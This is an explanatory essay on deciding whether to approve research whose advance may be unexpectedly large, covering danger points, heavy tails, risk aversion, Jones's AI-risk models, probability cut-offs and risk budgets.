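# Deciding on research whose next step may be far larger than expected

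## The decision and the terms needed to discuss it

People who fund, approve or carry out research usually don't know how large an advance a project will make until it is over. In most fields, money and prestige are at stake. In a few, a very large advance could do severe harm, and whoever approves the work has to decide how much weight to give an unlikely outcome with enormous consequences.

A laboratory can pay for one of two projects. Project A will move its field forward by exactly two months' worth of progress at the field's usual pace. Project B has a 99% chance of moving it forward by one month's worth and a 1% chance of moving it forward by 101 months' worth, a little over eight years. The average advance is two months for both, since 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 101 = 2. Suppose the director also knows that a capability 50 months ahead would put some means of mass harm within easy reach. Project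 B has a 1% chance of getting there, while Project A has none. If the director looked only at the average advance, there would be no reason to prefer either project.

Weapons physicists faced this kind of decision before the first nuclear test. Collider laboratories faced it before they ran their machines at new energies, and virologists faced it when they altered viruses to learn what makes them spread. AI developers face it with each large training run. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating AI companies, suggests that they may need contingency plans for a run that "ends up more capable than expected".

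### Steps, jumps and danger points

A *research step* is one project or experiment that someone can approve or refuse as a unit. Philosophers of science disagree about which unit to use when judging whether research is worth pursuing. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, lists theories, research programmes, questions and experiments among the candidates. The project or experiment is the natural unit for decisions about danger, because that is what a funder or a safety board can stop. However, a board that approves a programme as twenty separate steps, looking at each one alone, may never consider the programme as a whole.

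*Step size* is how far a research step moves a capability or quantity. Nobody knows it until the step has been taken. It has no fixed relation to the project's budget, staff or duration.

A *jump* is a step far larger than the earlier trend predicted. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by extending the past trend and counting how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same improvement. By this measure, computer chess jumped a little over five years in 2007. Extending the trend takes judgment, and the measure fails for the first item of a new kind, because going from zero to one counts as infinitely many years of progress. Setting such cases aside, AI Impacts considers jumps of more than about ten years rare. Project B's large outcome would be a jump just under that size.

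A *danger point* is the level of a capability or quantity beyond which severe harm follows. Climate warming may have one, and so may the transmissibility of a virus. The location of a danger point may be unknown.

Danger can also be expressed as a rate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI regulation, uses two such rates, which it credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Step hazard* is the danger of advancing, measured per unit of advance. *State hazard* is the danger of remaining at a level, measured per unit of time. On a mountain, the first would be the danger of each stretch climbed and the second the danger of each day spent high up. A slower climb takes more days over the same stretches, so it adds only to the second danger. Hazards accumulate, and a total hazard of *H* gives a probability of disaster of 1 − e^(−*H*). For example, a hazard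 of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11 percent.

The director's choice looks very different under the two descriptions of danger. Projects A and B accumulate the same hazard on average if every month of advance carries the same step hazard, but only Project B carries any hazard if all the harm lies beyond one danger point 50 months away.

A *probability cut-off* is a rule that forbids a step when its chance of being large exceeds a stated figure. An example is "Refuse any project with more than a 1 percent chance of a jump", which Project B, at exactly 1 percent, would pass. AI Futures Project gives a similar rule as an illustration, in which each company "must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". That rule limits the chance of disaster, whereas a probability cut-off limits the chance of a large step, and the two chances can differ when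 the danger point is very near or very far. AI Futures Project concedes that its figure is enormous by the standards of other industries. The US aviation regulator allows at most one chance in a billion of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

### Averages, spreads and tails

A *probability distribution* gives the possible sizes of a step and the chance of each. Project B's step has a 99 percent chance of being one month and a 1 percent chance of being 101 months. The *expected value* is the average of the possible sizes, weighted by their chances. For Project B, it is two months.

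Fischer uses the same kind of sum to value an experiment by what scientists can expect to learn from it:

EEG(*E*) = Σ *p*(*Oᵢ*) · EG(*Oᵢ*)

Here the *Oᵢ* are the possible outcomes of experiment *E*, *p*(*Oᵢ*) is the chance of each outcome if the experiment goes ahead, and EG(*Oᵢ*) is the gain in knowledge from that outcome. With harm in place of gain, the sum gives the expected harm of a research step. *Tail risk* is the part of this expected harm that comes from rare, very large outcomes. With the danger point 50 months away, all of Project B's expected harm is tail risk.

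Two features of the sum matter for dangerous research. The chances in it are the assessor's own degrees of belief, so two careful assessors can reach different totals for the same experiment. The sum also covers only the outcomes that somebody has thought to list, so a jump that nobody has imagined gets a weight of zero. Röntgen did not anticipate X-rays, and Penzias and Wilson did not anticipate the cosmic microwave background. Fischer calls not knowing what is even possible "modal uncertainty".

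A *mean-preserving spread* is a change that makes an outcome more uncertain and leaves its average the same. Replacing Project A with Project B is one. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, proved that three ways of saying "more uncertain" come to the same thing:

- The riskier outcome equals the safer one plus noise that averages zero. Project B is Project A plus a noise term of −1 month (99 percent) or +99 months (1 percent).
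- Someone has moved probability from the middle of the distribution towards both ends, keeping the average where it was.
- Every risk-averse person prefers the safer outcome, or at least does not prefer the riskier one.

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the measure most people use, but Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that it does not agree with the other three. We can learn very little about a research step's tail risk from its variance alone. For example, a Project C that yields nothing about 96 times in 100 and 51.5 months the rest of the time has the same average and variance as Project B. Yet it can never pass a danger point 60 months away, while Project B can. If the danger point is 50 months away, Project C passes it almost four times as often as Project B.

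The 1970 proof covers only quantities that stay within fixed bounds, and Rothschild and Stiglitz left the unbounded case open. The unbounded case is relevant here because the worry about research is often that nobody can name an upper bound.

A distribution has a *heavy tail* when very large values, though rare, are far more common than under a bell curve or an exponential distribution. In a *thin tail*, the chances of large values fall much faster. Human height has a thin tail, and no adult is ten times as tall as the average. Wealth has a heavy tail, since some fortunes are many thousands of times the average. To see the difference, we can compare an exponential distribution with a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed form, using an exponent of 2 for the Pareto and an average of 1 for both.

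| Chance of a value above | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 20 | about 1 in 485 million | 1 in 1,600 |

Doubling the threshold makes the chance of exceeding it about 22,000 times smaller under the exponential distribution, but only four times smaller under the Pareto. Under either distribution, fifty completed projects in a field would most likely include none with a value above 10.

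Researchers disagree about which shape their own results have. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives reasons to expect few large jumps in any field where many people are already working hard to improve the same measure. The work divides into many streams on separate subproblems. If progress on one subproblem can substitute for progress on another, total progress is the sum of many contributions, and a jump in one stream barely changes it. Researchers also take the easy gains first, which leaves fewer large ones to find. This argument is persuasive if each stream has a fairly thin tail. If one stream can produce an advance a hundred times the usual total, the total can jump by that much too. The DeepMind paper also gives reasons to expect large jumps. A new technique may start well above the current baseline, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a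 writer on AI risk, has argued that gains in machine intelligence could compound until they come fast enough in calendar time to amount to a jump.

The last two terms describe people's attitudes to gambles. *Risk aversion* is preferring a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average, as when someone takes $50 over a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Economists represent it with a concave utility function, in which each further dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before. The mathematics does not settle whether the value of a scientific advance follows the same kind of curve.

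*Ambiguity aversion* is a dislike of gambles whose probabilities are unknown. The standard example comes from Ellsberg's 1961 article *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Offered $100 for drawing red, most people choose the urn with the known ratio, and they choose it again when the prize is for drawing black. No set of probabilities can justify both choices, because red and black cannot both have a probability below one half in the unknown urn. Ellsberg gathered these replies informally, "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", but he could point to a nearly identical experiment with similar results.

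The director in the opening example knows that Project B's chance of a jump is 1 percent. Real proposals are more like the second urn. The economist Frank Knight had already distinguished situations in which a decision-maker has no record of frequencies, or in which the event is one of a kind. Both tend to be true of a novel experiment. An ambiguity-averse director might accept a chance of exactly 1 percent but refuse one that lies somewhere between 0 and 2 percent.

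### Three uncertainties that people run together

"We don't know how dangerous this is" can mean that nobody knows how large the step will be, where the danger point is, or how bad it would be to pass it. Each of these unknowns requires a different calculation.

Projects A and B differ only in what the director knows about step size, and the example so far has kept the danger point fixed at 50 months. Changing only that assumption changes how the projects' risks compare. If the danger point is a month and a half ahead, the ranking reverses, because Project A is certain to pass it and Project B still has only a 1 percent chance. If nobody knows where it is, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the next 200 months, the risks are equal. Project A's chance of passing it is 2/200, or 1 percent, and Project B's is 0.99 × 1/200 + 0.01 × 101/200, which is also 1 percent.

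Uncertainty about severity is different again, because a director who counts expected deaths can replace the possible tolls with their average. If passing the danger point would kill either 10,000 or 1,000,000 people, with even odds, the director can multiply the average, 505,000, by the chance of passing it. For Project B, with the danger point back at 50 months, that gives 5,050 expected deaths, the same as if the toll were known to be 505,000. This shortcut fails if going further past the danger point does more harm, because the size of the step then affects the toll as well as the chance of incurring it. It also fails for a director who is risk-averse about lives.

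Climate economists have distinguished most sharply between uncertainty about a danger point's location and uncertainty about its severity. In a model of climate treaties, Barrett (2013) found that countries can easily coordinate to stay short of a catastrophic danger point, provided they know where it is and the benefits of avoiding it are high relative to the costs. His results changed when the location was uncertain, but not when the severity of the catastrophe was. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* describes the same contrast in experiments. Both works concern many parties who each hope that the others will pay, so their results do not transfer directly to one director with one budget.

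The director's problem breaks into three questions. The first is whether uncertainty about the size of a step calls for more caution than a known step of the same average size. The three placements of the danger point above gave three different answers, so a general answer will need conditions. The second is whether a probability cut-off is a good rule, given that a 1 percent cut-off treats Project B exactly as it treats a project with a 1 percent chance of a 1,000-month step. The third is whether small projects are safe. A funder can see a project's budget and aim in advance, but not the size of its step. Whether a small budget or a modest aim is a good guide to step size depends on how large the advances from small projects have been in the past.

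## Theory of a single step: when uncertainty about its size calls for caution

Whether uncertainty about the size of a step calls for caution depends mostly on how fast harm grows with size. If doubling the advance exactly doubles the harm, a director can ignore the uncertainty and consider only the average size. If doubling the advance quadruples the harm, uncertainty itself raises the expected harm. If harm begins only at a danger point, uncertainty can count against a project or in its favour.

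### Three harm curves

Suppose harm is proportional to size, so a step of size *X* does harm *cX* for some constant *c*. The expected harm is then *c* times the average step size, whatever the spread. Projects A and B both average two months, so each has an expected harm of 2*c*.

A constant step hazard nearly matches this case. With a hazard of 0.01 per month of advance, Project A has a 1.98 percent chance of disaster and Project B has a 1.62 percent chance. The more uncertain project is slightly safer because disaster can happen only once. If it happens partway through a 101-month step, the hazard from the rest of the step adds no further risk.

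Now let harm grow with the square of size. An accidental release that spreads in a circle might behave like this, since one that travels twice as far covers four times the area. The variance of *X* is the average of its squares minus the square of its average, so

expected harm = *c* × (mean² + variance)

Project A has no variance and an expected harm of 4*c*. Project B has a variance of 99 and an expected harm of 103*c*, of which 99*c* comes from uncertainty about size.

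When there is a danger point, a step does a fixed harm *D* if it passes that point and none if it falls short. The expected harm is therefore *D* times the chance of passing, and the calculation does not use the average or variance of the step's size.

The table gives the expected harm of Projects A, B and C, with *c* set to 1 and *D* to 1,000. Project C yields either nothing or 51.5 months.

| How harm grows | Project A | Project B | Project C |
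|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| With the square of size | 4 | 103 | 103 |
| With the cube of size | 8 | about 10,300 | about 5,300 |
| Only beyond 50 months | 0 | 10 | 39 |
| Only beyond 60 months | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The square and the cube are both convex curves, which means that each further unit of advance does at least as much extra harm as the one before. A convex harm curve turned upside down is a concave utility function, so Rothschild and Stiglitz's proof about risk-averse people also shows that a mean-preserving spread never lowers expected harm when the harm curve is convex. In *Increasing risk .1. A definition*, a comment on the original paper, Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997) corrected an error in how one of that paper's lemmas constructs a spread and showed that the conclusions still hold.

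Project B is a spread of Project A, so a director can rank those two without knowing which convex curve applies. Neither Project B nor Project C is a spread of the other, and their ranking depends on the curve. They tie if harm grows with the square of size, but Project B is twice as bad as Project C if harm grows with the cube. If harm starts at ten months and rises in a straight line, Project C is nearly twice as bad as Project B. Knowing only that harm gets worse faster and faster therefore justifies some aversion to uncertainty, but isn't enough to choose between two uncertain projects.

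Heavy tails make the squared case harder to use. The Pareto distribution in the earlier table has infinite variance, so its expected squared harm is infinite. Real harm has a ceiling, if only because the number of people is finite. If harm stops growing at a size of 1,000, the expected squared harm is about 4, compared with 2 for an exponential distribution with the same average. If it stops growing at a size of one million, the figure is about 7.5, so a thousandfold disagreement about the ceiling less than doubles the expected squared harm. With cubed harm, the expected value would grow almost in proportion to the ceiling, and the decision would depend on the ceiling, which nobody can estimate well.

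### A danger point at 10

Many fears about research concern a danger point. In a fuller example of this case, the danger point is at 10 units, and each unit of advance is worth 1. A step beyond 10 brings no benefit and causes a disaster valued at −100.

A certain step of 3 is worth +3. Now take a project with a 95 percent chance of advancing 1 unit and a 5 percent chance of advancing 41. Its average advance is also 3, since 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 41 = 3. Its value is

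0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05

The director should approve the certain project and refuse the uncertain one. All the damage comes from the 5 percent chance of the large outcome. The size of that outcome hardly matters, since 41 does no more harm than 11 would.

The average limits the chance of disaster. If a step can't be negative and averages 3, the chance that it reaches 10 is at most 30 percent, because anything more would push the average above 3. A project very close to that limit has a 70 percent chance of yielding nothing and a 30 percent chance of landing just past 10. It is worth about −30, but its variance is only about 21, compared with 76 for the project with the 41-unit outcome. A director who screened projects by variance would therefore prefer the one that is six times as likely to end in disaster.

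The effect reverses when the average step is beyond the danger point. A step known to be 12 always causes the disaster and is worth −100. A step with an even chance of being 4 or 20 also averages 12, but it passes the danger point only half the time, so its value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 100 = −48. Uncertainty halves the chance of disaster, but the director should still refuse.

Other spreads with an average of 12 can change the decision. A step that has a 97 percent chance of being 9 and a 3 percent chance of being 109 also averages 12. Its expected value is 0.97 × 9 − 0.03 × 100 = +5.73, so the director should proceed if expected value is the right standard. Most of the time the project stops just short of the danger point, and the rare failures are no worse than the certain failure of a step known to be 12.

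If a step of exactly the average size would stop short of the danger point, uncertainty around that average can only add danger, and if it would pass that point, uncertainty can only reduce danger. Research directors will mostly be in the first position, since few would consider a project they expected to end in disaster. However, someone who fears that even an ordinary next step would pass the danger point is in the second position, and for that person an uncertain step may be no worse than a predictable one.

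When nobody knows where the danger point is, the chance that a step of size *X* passes it rises gradually with *X* instead of jumping at a single size, and that chance is a harm curve. The curve is convex over any range in which the danger point is more likely to lie further out, and there a spread in step size adds danger. Where the danger point is more likely to lie close by, the curve is concave and a spread reduces danger. Where it is equally likely to lie anywhere, the curve is a straight line and a spread has no effect, which is why Projects A and B were equally risky in that case.

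### Three reasons to dislike an uncertain step

So far the director has cared only about averages, and all the caution has come from the curvature of harm, which is a fact about the world, like the area that a release covers. The director's own risk aversion can produce exactly the same choices. Suppose a step of size *X* kills *X*² people in one project, whose director counts every death equally, and *X* people in another, whose director regards twice the deaths as four times as bad. The sums are identical, so nobody could tell the two directors apart by watching what they approve.

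Better data on how outbreaks spread could change the first director's mind, while the second director's attitude is open to ethical argument but not to such data. Distinguishing the two directors' reasons also prevents double counting. If an assessor has already inflated the death toll of a large accident because large accidents are "worse than proportionally bad", a board that then applies its own risk aversion penalises the same outcome twice.

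Ambiguity aversion is also separate, because it concerns how well anyone knows the probabilities. In the example with the danger point at 10, a step passes that point with probability *p* and otherwise advances 1 unit. Its value is 1 − 101*p*. If *p* is known to be 0.5 percent, the step is worth about +0.5. If *p* could be anything from 0 to 1 percent, a director who uses the midpoint gets the same answer and proceeds, while one who uses the worst probability gets −0.01 and refuses. More study could narrow the range and bring the two directors into agreement, but it would not help resolve a disagreement over risk.

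There is also a kind of risk aversion that a concave utility function can't represent. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the theory of it, which she calls risk-weighted expected utility, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In the standard theory, an outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Buchak lets people give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble because they are the worse ones. For a gamble with two outcomes, the value is

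*u*(worse) + *r*(*p*) × [*u*(better) − *u*(worse)]

Here *p* is the chance of the better outcome and *r* is a function expressing the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the person discounts the chance of doing better than the worst case. The value of the project with a 5 percent chance of disaster then falls from −4.05 to about −8.9. The value of the step with a known 0.5 percent chance of disaster falls from about +0.5 to just below zero, so this director refuses it. For small chances of disaster, squaring *p* has nearly the same effect as doubling the probability of disaster. The worst-case director also doubled that probability when it lay between 0 and 1 percent, but Buchak's director does so even when the probability is known.

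The main support for the theory is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. No utility function, however curved, is consistent with both preferences. Buchak considers them rational, because a person may care about how a gamble's possible outcomes are spread and not only about each outcome separately. Critics reply that people with such preferences can make a plan and then want to abandon it halfway through, even though nothing unexpected has happened. This is a practical worry for a safety board that approves work in stages.

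### When the benefits level off

Concave utility matters for the benefits of research as well as its harms. The economist Charles Jones asked how large a risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for the economic growth that AI might bring. The figures below come from his working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), which a journal published the following year as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024).

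In Jones's simpler model, society chooses how intensively to use AI. Each unit of use, equivalent to a year, raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a small chance of extinction. This is a choice of step size under a constant step hazard. Further use is worthwhile until the ratio of the value of a year of life to a year's consumption reaches the growth rate divided by the risk. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and annual consumption at about $40,000 a person, a ratio of roughly 6. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar means less to them.

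How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, so there is no ceiling. Above 1 there is a ceiling, and people approach it sooner the higher γ is. With a risk of 1 percent per unit, growth divided by risk is 10. At γ = 1, society should then use AI for the equivalent of 40 years, multiply consumption by 55 and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. If the risk is 2 percent per unit, growth divided by risk is 5, which is below 6, so society shouldn't use AI at all. Jones calls these two risk figures "completely made up", so the result to take from them is how sharply the answer changes when the risk doubles.

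In his second model, society either adopts AI or doesn't, with no choice of intensity. Adoption carries a single risk of extinction at the start. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting, in percent. "Infinite consumption" means that AI immediately makes everyone infinitely rich. The last two columns also assume medical advances that halve the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent.

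| Curvature γ | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 | 93.4 | 57.2 | 95.1 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 29.0 | 30.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 26.5 | 26.9 |

We can check the middle row by hand. With γ = 2 and Jones's other assumptions, which include 2 percent growth without AI, society's discounted welfare is 325 without AI and 350 with infinite consumption. Unlimited wealth adds only 25, because people in a rich country are already near the ceiling and ordinary growth would take them closer anyway. Risking everything for that gain makes sense only if the chance of losing is below 25/350, or 7.1 percent. Longer lives aren't subject to the same ceiling. With 10 percent growth, halving mortality raises the total from about 342 to 458, and the acceptable risk rises with it.

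For a research step of uncertain size, the first two columns matter most. At γ = 2, going from very fast growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by little more than two percentage points, so if the benefits of a jump are mostly material, even an enormous upside justifies little extra risk. People who argue for a risky project because it might succeed far beyond expectations are assuming either that γ is close to 1 or that some benefits, such as longer lives, don't level off.

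Jones's conclusions are less cautious about mortality than they may first appear. When he gave future generations more weight by lowering the discount rate, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 with infinite consumption and no medical gains fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. With the medical gains, it rose from 30.4 to 91.2 percent. These figures depend on treating a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones points out that many people would consider the first worse and would accept less risk. His model includes curvature in the value of consumption but no risk aversion about the number of lives lost together. It also leaves out the option to wait until the technology is safer.

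### Choosing how far to depart from what is known

In these examples the director accepted or refused a step whose odds were fixed in advance. Researchers usually have some control over those odds, because they can choose how far a new design departs from anything tried before. Callander (2011) modeled this choice in *Searching and Learning by Trial and Error*. In the model, all possible designs lie along a line, with similar designs close together. The performance of each design is the height above the line of a randomly wandering path, called a Brownian motion. Researchers know the path's height only at the designs that somebody has already tried.

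Beyond the furthest design tried so far, the variance of a new design's performance is σ² times its distance from that frontier, where σ² measures how erratically performance changes from one design to the next. If σ² is 1, the standard deviation is 2 for a design 4 units out and 4 for a design 16 units out. Filling a gap between two known designs is safer. *Social Experimentation with Interdependent and Expanding Technologies* (Garfagnini and Strulovici, 2015) gives the variance there as σ² times the product of the new design's distances to the two known ones, divided by the gap between them. With σ² still at 1, the variance halfway across a gap of 4 units is 1, compared with 2 for a design the same 2 units beyond the frontier.

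In this model, a director can choose the distance moved but learns the step size, which is the change in performance, only afterwards. The model gives a reason to expect modest results from modest departures, but only because it assumes that performance at any given distance follows a bell curve, which has thin tails. With σ² = 1 and no upward trend, a design 4 units out has about one chance in 3.5 million of improving performance by 10. If a field's real results have heavy tails, the model will badly understate the chance of a jump from a modest departure.

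Callander and Matouschek (2019) added risk aversion in *The Risk of Failure*. In their model, a series of researchers each observe what their predecessors tried and either keep the best known design or move beyond the frontier. Performance tends to rise with distance, and so does uncertainty. The mathematical appendix shows that the best distance is shorter when the path is rougher or the researcher is more risk-averse, and longer when current performance is higher.

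A calculation with a utility function of the type they use shows how strong these effects can be. Let utility be *x* − e^(−*x*), where *x* is performance. The second term adds a large penalty for losses at low performance and almost none at high performance. If performance rises by 0.25 on average per unit of distance and σ² is 1, the best distance is four times current performance, so a researcher at 0 doesn't move, a researcher at 1 moves 4 units, and a researcher at 2 moves 8. If σ² rises to 1.5, the researcher at 1 moves only 0.6 units.

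Over time this creates what Callander and Matouschek call a performance trap. Researchers who are doing badly can't risk a failure, so they stop experimenting and never learn how to do better, while those doing well can withstand failures and move further. On average, an initial gap between two groups persists or grows. There is some evidence that people who fund research avoid risk. *The Risk of Caution* reports three experiments in which the rewards favoured high-risk research projects, but most of the master's students taking part still chose lower-risk ones.

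Two further results in the appendix bear on how laboratories try to control risk. The first is that researchers who will be around to use what they learn take longer first steps. The second concerns pilots, in which a laboratory puts only part of its resources into the new design. The smaller the pilot can be, the further a risk-averse laboratory should move, because halving the share of its budget in the new design and doubling the distance leaves the expected gain the same but halves the variance of its overall result. Moving further is sensible when a failed pilot loses only the money put into it. It could be dangerous when the harm doesn't shrink with the budget, since a small quantity of a novel virus can start the same epidemic as a large one.

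In this model, higher performance is always better, and risk aversion means fear of failure. But the danger in the research considered here often comes from success. A virologist studying what makes a virus transmissible, for example, could do the most harm by succeeding. Fear of failure therefore protects the public only by accident. If the leading laboratories count only performance, the model predicts that they will take the longest steps, and they may also be closest to a danger point.

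Uncertainty can even attract researchers who aren't risk-averse, provided that they can abandon a failure. Suppose a new method has an even chance of performing 10 better or 10 worse than the current one. Trying it once gains nothing on average. The researcher then keeps it if it is better and otherwise goes back to the old method, so the second round is 5 better on average. If the two outcomes are 20 better and 20 worse, the second round is 10 better on average. This "option value" is central to the model of Garfagnini and Strulovici, whose researchers are indifferent to risk and live for two periods. Even so, they found that bold experimentation eventually stops, because some attempt beyond the frontier turns out so badly that nobody wants to build on it. If a failure could be an irreversible disaster, researchers couldn't go back to the old method afterwards, so they would lose this reason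 to prefer the wider spread.

### When a cautious person experiments more

The models so far suggest that a funder who wants smaller steps should appoint risk-averse people. *A note on optimal experimentation under risk aversion* (Keller, Novák and Willems, 2018) reports an exception. Experiments produce information that reduces later risk, and a risk-averse person may value that enough to experiment more than a less risk-averse colleague. A working paper of the same title by Novák and Willems (2018) sets out the mathematics.

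A researcher divides time between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project pays an amount *s* at random moments, on average once per period. The risky project is either good or bad. If it is good, it pays an amount *h* on average λ times per period. If it is bad, it never pays. A single payment proves that the project is good, and a long silence makes it look steadily worse. The researcher continues until the probability that the project is good falls to a stopping level *p*\*:

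*p*\* = (*r*/λ)*u*(*s*) / [(*r*/λ + 1)(λ*u*(*h*) − *u*(*s*)) + (*r*/λ)*u*(*s*)]

Here *r* is the researcher's discount rate and *u* is the utility function. A lower *p*\* means the researcher is more willing to experiment. The table compares a risk-neutral researcher with a risk-averse one whose utility is the square root of the payment. The safe project pays 4, and *r* is 1.

| Risky project, if good | Risk-neutral researcher stops at | Risk-averse researcher stops at |
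|---|---|---|
| Pays 16, once per period | 14.3 percent | 33.3 percent |
| Pays 1, ten times per period | 5.7 percent | 2.2 percent |

The risk-averse researcher gives up much earlier when the good project pays large sums rarely, as most people would expect, but persists for longer when it pays small sums often. Novák and Willems proved that the change comes exactly where *h* equals *s*, and that the same ordering holds for a cooperating team. Chancelier, De Lara and De Palma had earlier proved that risk-averse people always experiment less, but their assumptions covered only the case in which *h* is larger than *s*.

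A preference for steady payments is also part of the explanation. Frequent payments quickly show whether the project is good, so the period of doubt is short. After that, a risk-averse person prefers a steady stream of small payments to occasional large ones, and here the risky project offers the steady stream. Most projects that could produce a jump look more like the first row of the table, with rare, large payoffs. For those, the cautious researcher stops sooner, as one would ordinarily expect.

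The exception also depends on failure being mild. In this model, a bad project at worst yields nothing. If the researcher learns that a project is bad through a disaster, the information comes too late to use. The argument applies to dangerous research only where tests can detect the danger before anyone passes the danger point. A cautious director might then fund more such tests than a bold one would.

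## Theory of probability cut-offs: what a maximum chance of a large step does and fails to do

A probability cut-off is attractive to a director with hundreds of proposals to judge because it doesn't need a fresh calculation for each one. A board needs only one number to apply it, the chance of a large step. For some projects, the cut-off gives the same answer as a full calculation of expected value.

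### Where a cut-off comes from

Suppose a project is worth *B* if its step stops short of the danger point and costs *L* if the step goes past it. If the chance of going past is *p*, the expected value is

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*

This is positive when *p* is below

*B* / (*B* + *L*)

With a benefit of 3 and a loss of 100, the break-even chance of disaster is 3/103, or 2.9 percent. In the earlier example with the danger point at 10, the uncertain project had a benefit of only 1 when it went well, so its break-even chance was 1/101, just under 1 percent. Its actual chance of disaster was five times that.

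A fixed cut-off is right for only one ratio of loss to benefit. A 1 percent cut-off is right when the loss is 99 times the benefit, and a 5 percent cut-off when it is 19 times. The table shows what happens at other ratios. A 1 percent cut-off allows every project in the fourth column and rules out every project in the fifth.

| Benefit | Loss | Break-even chance | Value if the chance is 0.9 percent | Value if the chance is 2 percent |
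|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 23 percent | +28.8 | +27.4 |
| 3 | 100 | 2.9 percent | +2.1 | +0.9 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3 percent | −6.0 | −17.1 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.03 percent | −87.0 | −197.1 |

The rule rejects a project worth 27.4 and approves one worth −87. The remedy is to lower the cut-off as the possible disaster gets worse, which is the idea behind the title of *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). The essay compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. There were no large statistical trials to draw on in either case, and the essay argues that rough expert probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is itself one of the options.

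The break-even formula compares a project with doing nothing. If the director could instead spend the money on a safe project worth *S*, the risky one must be worth more than *S*, and the break-even chance falls to (*B* − *S*)/(*B* + *L*). With a benefit of 3, a loss of 100 and a safe alternative worth 2, the break-even chance is slightly below 1 percent instead of 2.9 percent.

A board may still prefer a fixed cut-off, because a project's sponsors are usually the ones who estimate its benefit. With a loss of 100 and a 5 percent chance of disaster, a project must be worth about 5.3 to break even. Sponsors whose project is really worth 1 could pass that test by exaggerating the benefit a little more than fivefold. Under a fixed cut-off, exaggerating the benefit gains them nothing, although they could still understate the chance of disaster.

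### Many steps, and steps cut into pieces

A director who approves a hundred independent steps, each with a 1 percent chance of disaster, obeys a 1 percent cut-off every time, but the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. If all hundred outcomes depended instead on a single unknown fact, such as whether a certain reaction can happen at all, a harmless first step would show that the others were harmless too, and the total chance would stay at 1 percent.

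A 63 percent chance of disaster over a hundred steps may be acceptable. Suppose each successful step is worth 3, and a disaster is worth −100 and ends the programme. The hundred steps are then worth about +125 on average, so a director who cares only about expected value should start. But many people would choose a 1 percent cut-off because that chance of disaster seems tolerable for society, and they would not knowingly have agreed to 63 percent. The case for continuing also weakens if benefits level off, as consumption does in Jones's models, because the hundredth step then adds less than the first but is just as dangerous.

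People who object to the total risk can set a *risk budget*, a limit on the chance of disaster from a whole programme. A budget of 5 percent spread evenly over a hundred independent steps allows each about 0.05 percent, but an even spread is rarely the best one. With a budget of 1 percent, a director could fund one project worth 10 that uses all of it, or five projects worth 15 in total that use about 0.2 percent each. All six would pass a 1 percent cut-off applied to each project, so the cut-off gives no reason to prefer any of them.

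A budget also keeps sponsors from getting around a cut-off by dividing a project into smaller steps. Two independent steps with a 4 percent chance of disaster each will both pass a 5 percent cut-off, but together they carry a 7.8 percent chance. With enough divisions, sponsors can get almost anything through. For example, ten steps at just under 5 percent each carry about a 40 percent chance of disaster together. If the board measures risk in hazards, which add, dividing a project doesn't change its total. A 4 percent chance is a hazard of 0.041, so two such steps total 0.082, which exceeds the 0.051 that a 5 percent budget allows.

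Dividing a project can make it safer if the laboratory studies the result of the first part before deciding on the second. A risk budget allows for this, since a second part that never goes ahead uses none of the budget. But someone has to be able to see the whole programme, including the parts run by other laboratories. A monthly cap on risk, like AI Futures Project's, doesn't limit the total risk, because the budget starts again each month.

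### How far past the line

A cut-off takes no account of how far a step goes past the limit. Banks have long used a similar measure, value at risk, which is the loss that a portfolio has only a small stated chance, such as 1 percent, of exceeding. It does not show how much larger the loss could be.

*Expected shortfall* is the average outcome in the worst cases, such as the worst 1 percent. The exponential and Pareto distributions from the earlier table, which both average 1, show how it differs from a probability cut-off. The chance of a step above 5 is 0.7 percent under the exponential and 1 percent under the Pareto, so both satisfy a rule that caps this chance at 1 percent. But the average step in the worst 1 percent of cases is 5.6 under the exponential and 10 under the Pareto.

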